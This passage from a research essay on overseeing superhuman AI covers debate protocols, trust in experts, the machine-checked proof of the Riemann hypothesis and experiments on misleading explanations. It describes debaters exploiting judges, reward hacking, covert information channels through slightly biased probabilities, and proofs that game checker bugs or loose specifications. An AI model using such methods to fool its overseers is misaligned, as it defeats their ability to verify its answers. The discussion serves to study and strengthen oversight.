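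An average error rate can make a judge look much safer than they are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) acknowledges this kind of limitation in its own experiments. The researchers assigned the statements that debaters argued for, so the results describe the average case. Citing Voudouris and colleagues, the paper distinguishes this from the worst case over all the claims a dishonest debater could choose. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge during training unless rules, such as word limits, restrict them.

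*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) discusses ways to make debate more robust to systematic errors by the judge, but presents them as only a partial remedy. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed as an open question whether debate could work if the judge were wrong about a limited set of questions. A judge who knew which questions those were could avoid them, but recognising one's own errors in an unfamiliar field is part of the original problem.

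### What else the judge learns

A debate may be unsafe even when its verdict is correct. A debater can often win with many different true arguments, and may pick among them for reasons that have nothing to do with the question. For example, two systems could lead a doctor to the right dose while choosing true evidence that also makes their developer's other products look good. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this freedom in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

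A mathematical analysis of doubly-efficient debate shows that Alice can convey information about a matter the judge never asked about. Her stated probabilities only have to be close to the truth, so she can make each one slightly too high or too low without losing. If *K* is 1, the judge's test allows errors of up to about 1 in 600. She conveys the information by consistently leaning one way. Each probability reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

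Holland and colleagues propose that Bob should also look for errors that are biased in the same direction over several rounds. This would limit how far Alice could bias her statements, but it would give the judge more work and would not stop her from choosing which truths to mention. Their result measures how much information the debate contains about the other matter, not whether a human judge would notice that information or change their mind because of it.

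### Debaters who have to learn

Most theory about debate asks who would win if both debaters already knew how the judge would rule. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (November 2026) argued that this leaves out training, during which the debaters may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions and see the judge's verdict on each debate, but never the true answer. The debaters must learn from the verdicts what the judge accepts, and the researchers count how many wrong answers they give while learning.

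A result from Lechner and colleagues changes the case for making the debaters compete. They construct problems that opposed debaters cannot learn to solve, but that cooperating debaters can learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose their arguments so that they learn the most from the judge's verdicts. But these debaters all want to find the right answer, so the result does not show that cooperation is safe with systems that might deceive the judge.

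Mistakes by the judge also do more damage in this model than in ordinary machine learning. A system trained on examples, a few of them mislabelled, can eventually reduce its error rate to about the share of wrong labels. In debate, on some problems where the debaters would make 10 mistakes with a perfect judge, 100 wrong verdicts can multiply that number to something on the order of 1,000.

Lechner and colleagues also question the usual assumption that a superhuman system's main advantage is computing power. They think the advantage is more likely to be that the system has learned facts about the world that people have not. The judge in the ledger debate lacks only time and can read the last entry. But if a dispute about a vasopressor dose depends on a pattern that one system has learned from millions of patient records, the doctor may have no single entry to look up.

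## The case that some expertise cannot be recognised from outside

Sceptics about expertise think that in whole fields there is nothing an outsider can look up to settle a dispute. They argue that judging an explanation, a record, a check or a debate in those fields takes the same knowledge the outsider lacks.

### What a layman can find out about an expert

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity theory is correct. He could gather the evidence for any one ordinary belief, but life is too short to do it for all of them. He did badly at calculus and doubts that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity. A layman may be unable to do an expert's research, judge its quality or even understand it. The right questions might expose a few obvious quacks, but to find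 out whether his doctor was incompetent, Hardwig would generally have to know what doctors know.

Hardwig argues that a layman should usually still defer to an expert, because her judgment is better than his. He can have good reasons to believe that she has good reasons for her view, such as evidence that she has studied the question for years. He can raise objections, but only she can tell whether they are any good, and he may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to him. Experts also defer to one another. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

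Goldman notes that Hardwig, in a 1991 paper, called this kind of trust "at least partially blind". A layman can check one doctor by asking another, but that only adds a link to the chain of people he relies on. The chain must end with someone who has the evidence. If no doctor can assess what an AI system has learned, the chain ends with the system.

### Cognitive islands

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks where this problem is worst. He calls a field a cognitive island if only people with expertise in it can recognise expertise in it. A field must meet two conditions:

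1. It has no test whose result an outsider can judge.
2. It has no link to another field that has such a test.

Car repair meets neither condition. Anyone can tell whether the car starts, and the trade depends on engineering, which has many visible successes and failures. Particle physics meets only the first. An outsider cannot tell good work from bad, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works.

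Nguyen thinks morality plausibly meets both conditions. An immoral person would not recognise good moral advice, and no other field seems to depend on moral conclusions in a way that would expose mistakes in them. He suggests that judging free jazz may be similar.

Isolation comes in degrees. Nguyen discusses the philosopher Elijah Millgram's suggestion that outsiders could hardly check high-end finance before the mortgage crash. Finance had tests and links, but they were so obscure that for a time it worked much like an island. Nguyen calls such a field a cognitive swamp.

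Outsiders can also use the links between fields to tell when to stop trusting one. In *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, Nguyen (2018) imagines an obscure branch of economics that outsiders trust because it has university departments and a journal. If all the fields that draw on it begin to fail their own tests, outsiders have a reason to distrust it, even though they still cannot understand it.

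### How poor judgment finds poor advisers

On an island, people have to choose advisers using the same judgment they want the advisers to improve, and no practical failure exposes a bad choice the way a car that won't start exposes a bad mechanic. In Nguyen's example, a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose a moral adviser as bad as himself or worse. The adviser confirms his views, he becomes surer of them, and his next choice is worse still. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can happen even to someone who conscientiously compares many advisers, because he may use the same faulty judgment every time.

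People who cannot recognise experts might listen to everyone instead of choosing. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which this helped only if the more confident people were also more often right. Without that assumption, the most entrenched beliefs spread.

AI developers could create a similar trap if they trained a system on people's ratings of its moral advice. The training would favour advice that the raters already found convincing. A rater who later consulted the system might hear their own opinions back, better argued, and take this as independent support for them.

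### Paying for knowledge that you cannot assess

In *What Money Cannot Buy*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that people who cannot tell real expertise from imitation cannot reliably hire experts, however rich they are. In a later post, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, he suggests that there is probably some way for Jeff Bezos to cure cancer in five years with a billion dollars, and that somebody may even know what it is. But Bezos could not pick that person out from the thousands who claim to know, some of whom sincerely believe they do. Wentworth concludes that people cannot outsource knowledge and have to understand things themselves.

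Cancer is not really an island, because a cure would show up in patients' survival, and Bezos could refuse to pay until it did. But trials are slow and expensive, so he would have to decide which few of the thousands to test. Wentworth's examples of world peace and economic growth are harder, since a president who followed bad advice might never find out what better advice would have achieved. Wentworth's remedy helps least with a superhuman system, which may know things that nobody has the time or ability to learn.

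### Trust that starts from trust

Goldman offers novices five kinds of evidence for judging experts. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that all five fail in the long-running disputes where novices most need them. A well-prepared industry spokesman can out-argue a climate scientist. Agreement among scientists counts only if they are independent enough, but scientists have to rely on one another, and it takes inside knowledge to judge how much reliance is too much. Credentials do not settle the matter, because Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of people who spread doubt about well-established science. Each side accuses the other of financial motives and disputes the other's track record. Levy adds that when a track record is clear enough to settle a dispute, people have usually used it already.

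Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert passes judgment on a question in another field. A virologist, for example, may be a poor judge of whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Levy argues that a novice who chooses between disagreeing experts does much the same thing, with less knowledge than the virologist.

He accepts that people use Goldman's evidence and often gain knowledge from it, but he thinks they use it only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor of climate science, and someone who trusts a group of climate sceptics will trust the speakers it recommends. Both may have checked credentials carefully, but they reach different conclusions because they started by trusting different institutions.

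Levy would therefore stop trying to teach novices to choose experts and instead improve the signals that reach them. When people began moving to large, anonymous cities, buyers could no longer rely on knowing a seller's reputation, so laws, trade associations and stock exchanges took its place. Levy wants similar institutions for knowledge, to give reliable news sources a wider reach and make genuine experts more visible than charlatans. He warns that governments or companies could abuse the power this would give them.

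The proposal also needs someone who can tell which experts are genuine. Other doctors can do this for human doctors, but an institution that certified a superhuman system would be a novice too, unless it had a test that did not depend on understanding the answers. In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Grundmann advises laypeople to trust those whom science has admitted as members, and then to follow the consensus among them, unless there are signs of fraud or hostility to dissent. That is good advice about climate change, but scientists may have no informed consensus on an answer that none of them can assess.

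### Replies to the sceptics

Goldman replies to Hardwig that a novice can have reasons to think an expert has good reasons, which is almost exactly what Hardwig said in 1985. They differ more about experts who disagree. Hardwig thought that a layman who cannot rank the experts must either suspend judgment or choose on grounds that are not rational, whereas Goldman thinks the way they argue can justify a choice. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects Hardwig's claim that the layman has no evidence for what the expert tells him. If Almassi is right, people could depend on experts as much as Hardwig says without the paradox of knowing things for which they have no evidence.

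Johnny Brennan (2020) defends what he calls reserved optimism about novices. As Levy describes the proposal, people should examine how they judge experts and so learn to judge them better. Brennan admits this can be difficult. He asks, for example, how a novice could know that William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change, is outside his own field. Levy thinks the case is harder still, because climate science needs physicists. A doctor who examined her own judgement could learn that she tends to believe whichever system sounds most confident. She would then know to be careful, but she still would not know which system was right.

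Nguyen rejects the most pessimistic view, which he finds in Michael Cholbi's work. Cholbi argues that moral experts are useless as advisers because other experts do not need their advice and non-experts cannot recognise them. Nguyen answers that most people fall between these two groups. For example, someone might rely on a friend's quick judgment in an emergency because the two nearly always agree once both have had time to think.

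If people recognise experts by whether they agree with them, it is hard to see how they could recognise anyone more expert than themselves. Nguyen imagines a student whose adviser keeps challenging his views with new arguments. After thinking them over, the student usually finds the adviser's arguments better than his own, so he has reason to think that the adviser knows more.

The most promising role for explanations on an island is to point out things that people had missed but could then judge for themselves. A system could earn trust by doing this repeatedly. It could not earn trust this way with arguments that nobody could follow, and someone with bad enough judgment would be impressed by the wrong arguments. One person's well-founded trust also would not settle the matter for others. Nguyen agrees with Sarah McGrath that people with different moral views will choose different experts,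 so nobody can create a moral qualification that everyone accepts.

### Five tasks for a superhuman system

Whether a system's answer can be tested from outside depends more on the question than on how far the system exceeds human ability. The five tasks below run roughly from the easiest to test to the hardest:

| Task | Test open to an outsider | What the test leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | Play games and see who wins | Whether this move was the best one |
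| Writing a formal proof | Run a proof assistant | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Proposing a drug | Give it to a random half of the patients in a trial | Rare or long-delayed effects |
| Choosing a 50-year economic policy | None in time, though short-term forecasts provide a weak link | Most of the question |
| Making a moral judgment | None, though outsiders can check the facts it relies on | Whether the judgment is right |

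Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, so a record of wins is enough to show that a program plays well. People could test a single move by having two strong programs play on from the position many times, with and without that move. This resembles a debate in which the judge only has to see who won. Nobody needs an explanation to trust the program, though one might help a player improve.

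Checking without understanding works best for formal proofs, but the system has to supply a proof. Grundmann mentions the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them. A proof assistant could not have checked those answers as he gave them, and they would have failed the explanation standard. His record would still have been a good reason to take his next answer seriously.

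For drug candidates, trials can supply the record, explanations can help researchers choose which to test, and an opposing system could suggest side effects to measure. A successful trial also gives some support to the system's theory of the disease, but only if the system used that theory to find the drug. Otherwise the drug might have worked just as well if the theory had been false.

A country that tried four 50-year economic policies one after another would need 200 years. Even if all four succeeded, it could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 53%. Experts may also disagree afterwards about what happened. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. Other evidence suggests that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions, and researchers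 have not resolved the conflict.

Each of the earlier approaches can help a little. A good record of forecasting inflation a year ahead is some evidence of skill, though perhaps not of skill at forecasting 50 years ahead. Checks can confirm that a forecast follows from its assumptions. A rival system might point out a country where a similar policy failed, but neither system may be able to find the mistake in a long argument whose steps all seem plausible. An explanation could be the most useful if it identifies the assumptions that matter, because a government could watch for signs that one of them was failing and change the policy before the 50 years were up.

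Suppose a hospital asks the system whether to give its last intensive-care bed to a younger patient or to one who arrived first. People can check the patients' ages and chances of survival, but they cannot score the system's past moral judgments without making moral judgments of their own. In a debate, each side could raise considerations that the judge had overlooked, but the judge would still have to decide how much they mattered. An explanation could help the listener, as Nguyen's adviser helps the student, if the listener's moral sense is already sound.

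Success at the other four tasks would not show that a system gives good moral advice. Working reactors are evidence for particle physics because engineers use particle physics to build them. But a system's drugs could cure patients and its chess moves could win games even if its moral advice was terrible.

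## Machine-checked proofs that nobody understands

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He published 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant, but no paper explaining the argument. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof at the time. Anyone who applied the explanation standard would have had to withhold trust. Yet the day after the release, the people who work on Lean and its mathematical library announced that they had full confidence in the proof.

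### How a proof assistant works

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) sets out the definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement must either be an axiom or be a statement *B* that follows from two earlier ones, *A* and "if *A* then *B*". A person who knew no mathematics could check such a list by comparing symbols, but the list for any interesting theorem would be far too long. Mathematicians therefore write in ordinary language and leave out steps they expect colleagues to fill in.

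A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof. Lean, one such assistant, uses a different logical system from Hilbert's, but its checking is just as mechanical. Lean's central part is a small program called the kernel, which checks each step against a fixed set of rules. The proof can come from a person, an AI system or blind trial and error, because the kernel rejects any invalid step.

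The kernel also accepts axioms without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and a dishonest or careless author could add a fourth that assumes whatever is hard to prove. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a step, which makes Lean accept that step unproved. Checkers guard against both by listing every axiom a proof depends on.

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes a particular statement in Lean's language. A person then has to read that statement and decide whether it means what mathematicians intended, because no program can check this. The statement relies on definitions, which may rely on further definitions. Most of the common ones are in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

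Until recently, few mathematicians used this method for major results, because translating a proof into code took so long. The formal version of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Proving the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how easily a formal version can go wrong. His example states the theorem for *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* in ℕ, Lean's set of natural numbers. This looks right but is false, because ℕ includes 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

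Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but its kernel would reject any attempt to prove it. People would probably notice the mistake when every attempt failed.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Lean's website defines a prime as a number *n* that is greater than 1 and has no divisor strictly between 1 and *n*, then gives a proof that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor. Suppose the programmer forgot to require that *n* be greater than 1. There are no whole numbers strictly between 1 and 1, so 1 would count as prime. Since 1 divides everything, the theorem would be trivially true. A one- or two-line proof would pass every check without establishing anything about real primes.

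An expert would notice either slip in a few lines of code. But Buzzard reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines that are not in Mathlib. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library. The hardest define the exceptional "sporadic" groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them.

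He thinks Axiom's proof of the statement is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If the code described one of the sporadic groups incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. The proof is good evidence against a mistake like the one about Fermat, but not against one like the mistake about primes.

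*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal code but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### How volunteers checked the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the other zeros lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as it can to its expected value.

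Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the year before. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The exception for 1 is harmless, since the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input. Other people had written the statement in advance, so Alpöge and Claude could not adjust it to fit what they could prove.

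The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a joint statement of November 21. Two organisations that support the software, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed it. It goes through four tests that Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

1. **Is the formal statement right?** Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's version.
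2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same proof file.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Somewhere in 17 million lines, the code could have changed a definition. Volunteers therefore wrote out the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Volunteers ran them on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

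The volunteers used several checkers because a kernel can have bugs. Lean has already had one that could have let a false proof through, and an AI system trained to get its proofs accepted might find another. Agreement between checkers is much better evidence than agreement between copies of an AI model, because different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages. A proof that exploited a bug in one would probably fail in the others. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

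Alpöge had also produced a written version with Claude but thought it too unreadable to publish. He announced that it was more than 250,000 pages long, and many reports repeated the figure. Three days later he apologised and said it had been a joke, according to *« C'était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had made the document long on purpose, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still far too long for anyone to use as an explanation.

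Other mathematicians have started trying to understand the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and identifies one very hard estimate about primes, from which the hypothesis follows by well-understood steps. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) compares how well people had "digested" three AI-assisted results announced on the same day, and ranks the Riemann proof last.

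### Readable papers and checkable code

A proof that mathematicians can read may be less reliable than a machine-checked proof that they cannot, such as Alpöge's. On the day that Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

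On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model. About 45% came with Lean code. The company later withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

But Lean code did not guarantee that a computer had checked a paper's main result. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

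Even when the code proves the right theorem, its argument may differ from the one in the paper. Torres describes *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's September 2026 result about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. An overseer in this position would have excellent evidence that the answer is correct, but no evidence that the written explanation is.

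A proof made with AI can also be both readable by people and checked by machine. The most digested of the three results Tao compared is about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. With heavy help from AI, Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that a smooth flow obeying these equations can break down in finite time. They wrote the argument for people to read, and it also has a formal version in Lean.

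### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar dispute over the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that any counterexample would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that none of these arrangements could appear in a smallest possible counterexample, using calculations that nobody could repeat by hand.

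In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that accepting the four-color theorem meant changing what counted as a proof. He thought a mathematician should be able to survey a proof, meaning to go through it and see that it works. He considered relying on the computer to be more like relying on an experiment.

Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first, Simon gives ordinary proofs. Later, he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check, and the others accept them because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer had the same form, although people had better evidence that computers were reliable than the Martians had about Simon.

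Claude is more like Simon than Appel and Haken's computer was, because it came up with ideas that its human partner did not fully understand. But mathematicians ran the proof of the Riemann hypothesis through checkers that neither Claude nor Alpöge had written, rather than taking their word for it. The same kind of checking answered many doubts about the four-colour theorem, which Hales lists among the theorems with formal proofs, but it did not give anyone a proof they could survey.

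### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) make a modern version of Tymoczko's objection. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use. In the past, nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI systems can now produce such a proof without giving people the ideas, and the philosophers hold that a real solution needs both kinds of proof.

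They accept that an intelligible argument is not enough by itself. One of their examples is the mathematician William Thurston's work on three-dimensional shapes. It was a major insight, but critics complained that its incomplete proofs could block other people's progress.

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* adds that an intelligible proof has a special advantage as evidence, because a reader can in principle work through it and come to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it.

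In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, says he believes results that Lean has checked, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. By his standards, he doesn't know that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail, and will see from the attempt why two is the limit. A certificate from Lean doesn't give people that experience.

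*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with Thurston's remark that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis describes a theorem of his own that was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions. The definitions turned out to matter more than the theorem, because he used one of them to solve a well-known problem in his field.

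None of these objections is a reason to think the Riemann hypothesis is false. De Toffoli and Duede warn that formal proofs do not remove every source of error, but grant that a Lean proof "secures certainty". Like Bessis, they mainly question how valuable the result is to mathematicians. An overseer may only need to know whether the result is true. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now rely on those results without knowing why the hypothesis holds.

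Friedman's objection is more directly about trust, and he is right that most people have to believe the volunteers who ran the checkers and the experts who vetted Mathlib's definitions. Running the checks can also take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He said he could not vouch for it until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

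But this kind of authority is very different from that of an expert whose reasons nobody else can assess. Hardwig argued that a layman who checks one doctor by asking another has only added a link to the chain of people he relies on. With a Lean proof, the chain ends in a mechanical check that others can repeat and that does not depend on the ability or honesty of the system that found the proof. De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge that mathematicians already rely on one another for results outside their own specialties.

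Understanding still matters for judging claims that nobody has checked. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he says he expects the method to prove a still more general version of the hypothesis. The Lean checks provide almost no evidence about whether it will. Someone who understood why the proof worked could judge how likely it was to extend, and where it might fail.

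### Beyond mathematics

Software is the closest case outside mathematics, because engineers can prove that a program meets a formal specification. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, discusses using such proofs to decide whether to trust AI-written code. The specification can be wrong in the same way as the definition of a prime. Suppose an engineer wants a program to sort patients by age but specifies only that the ages in the output must never decrease. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The engineer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same patients as the input.

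Sorting is easy to specify, but nobody knows how to specify the right dose of a vasopressor. An AI system could prove that a certain dose keeps a simulated patient's blood pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury, a common target in treating sepsis. But the proof would apply only to the equations in the simulation. A doctor could accept every step of it and still have good reason not to give the dose, because the equations might not describe the real patient, or keeping the pressure above 65 might not be worth the strain on this patient's heart.

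Economic policy is harder still, because people disagree about the goal. One government might want the highest average income after 50 years, and another might accept slower growth to reduce poverty. A system could prove that a policy was best by either measure in an economic model, but the proof would not show which measure to use or whether the model was accurate.

Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant long before anyone could prove it, so they could test a proof when one arrived. Doctors have no agreed formal statement of what makes a dose right, and governments have none for a good economic policy.

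## Whether people can tell a correct explanation from a convincing one

When no program can check an answer, someone has to read the explanation and decide whether to believe it. Explanations are useful evidence only if readers accept right answers clearly more often than wrong ones. Researchers can measure this by giving people explanations of answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong.

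### Feeling that one understands

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants, 16 graduate students in the first study, then tried to write down step by step how some of the devices worked. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. The drop was larger for devices than for facts such as capital cities or for the plots of films.

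A doctor who has just read a fluent explanation of a vasopressor dose could test her understanding in the same way, by trying to write the explanation out in her own words. If she can't, she understood it less well than she thought, but even an explanation she can restate could be false.

Irrelevant detail can also make a bad explanation more satisfying. For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues wrote good and bad explanations of findings in psychology. The bad ones merely restated the finding. They then added a sentence about the brain to half of the explanations, without changing the logic. On a satisfaction scale from −3 to +3, 81 people with no training in neuroscience gave the bad explanations an average of about −0.7 without the brain sentence and +0.2 with it. The good explanations averaged about +0.9 either way.

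These readers could still tell good explanations from bad ones, but the irrelevant sentence cut the difference between them by more than half. It also swayed 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not 48 experts. Later experiments repeated the result, and Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a similar effect when they added irrelevant detail from a more fundamental science to explanations in other sciences. Anyone can in principle notice that an explanation is circular, but spotting a mistake about how a drug acts on a failing heart requires some knowledge of medicine.

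### When an explanation lets people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In their example, an AI system says that there is a way through a large maze. A person who hears only this must either solve the maze or trust the system. If the system also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. The paper compares the maze to NP problems, such as sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check.

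The maze also shows the limits of this kind of help. If the system says there is no way through, it has no path to draw. And if the path it draws crosses a wall, there may still be another that doesn't.

Fok and Weld argue from other people's experiments. They list 29 tasks in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations, and look for cases in which the person and the system together did better than either alone. They use this strict standard because an explanation can raise people's scores without helping them judge the advice. If people are right 60% of the time and a system is right 90% of the time, any explanation that persuades people to accept all of its answers will raise their score to 90%, even if they can't spot a single mistake.

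Explanations met the standard in only five of the tasks, including one with mazes and some with question answering. In three more, people also met it when they saw the system's answers and confidence without an explanation. Most of the remaining explanations, including one for sepsis treatment, only listed the information that had influenced the system most, as the list of patient data in the simulated ward did.

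The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld proposed it to account for results they already knew. They also had to decide which explanations counted as allowing verification. A stronger test would be to predict which explanations will help before anyone runs the experiment.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether factual claims were true, with the help of either a search engine's results or a language model's explanations. People who read the explanations were faster than people who read the search results, and about as accurate overall. But the search results gave people something to compare the claim with, whereas people who read an explanation tended to believe it even when it was wrong. Showing people an argument for each side reduced this problem, though it did not make them significantly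 more accurate than the search results did.

Two experiments from 2025 suggest which features of an explanation affect trust. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers. Longer explanations made them more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, two clues that even a novice can use.

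### Judging answers that people could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, designed an experiment to put people in the overseer's situation, where they must rely almost entirely on the explanation. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

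Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned a bonus of 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. The researchers divided them into five groups of 25, which differed in what they saw besides the answer:

| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Judgements that were correct |
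|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Random guessing would have been correct half the time, so even the best groups did only slightly better than chance. Suppose 60% of a system's answers are right, as in the earlier example of the recommended doses. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, an answer they accepted after reading a one-sided argument would have about a 66% chance of being right, compared with about 68% after reading arguments on both sides.

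Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. This conclusion fits one-sided arguments best, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the figures for the full reasoning do not support it. People who read the reasoning accepted far more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. They were also correct as often as people who read arguments for both sides.

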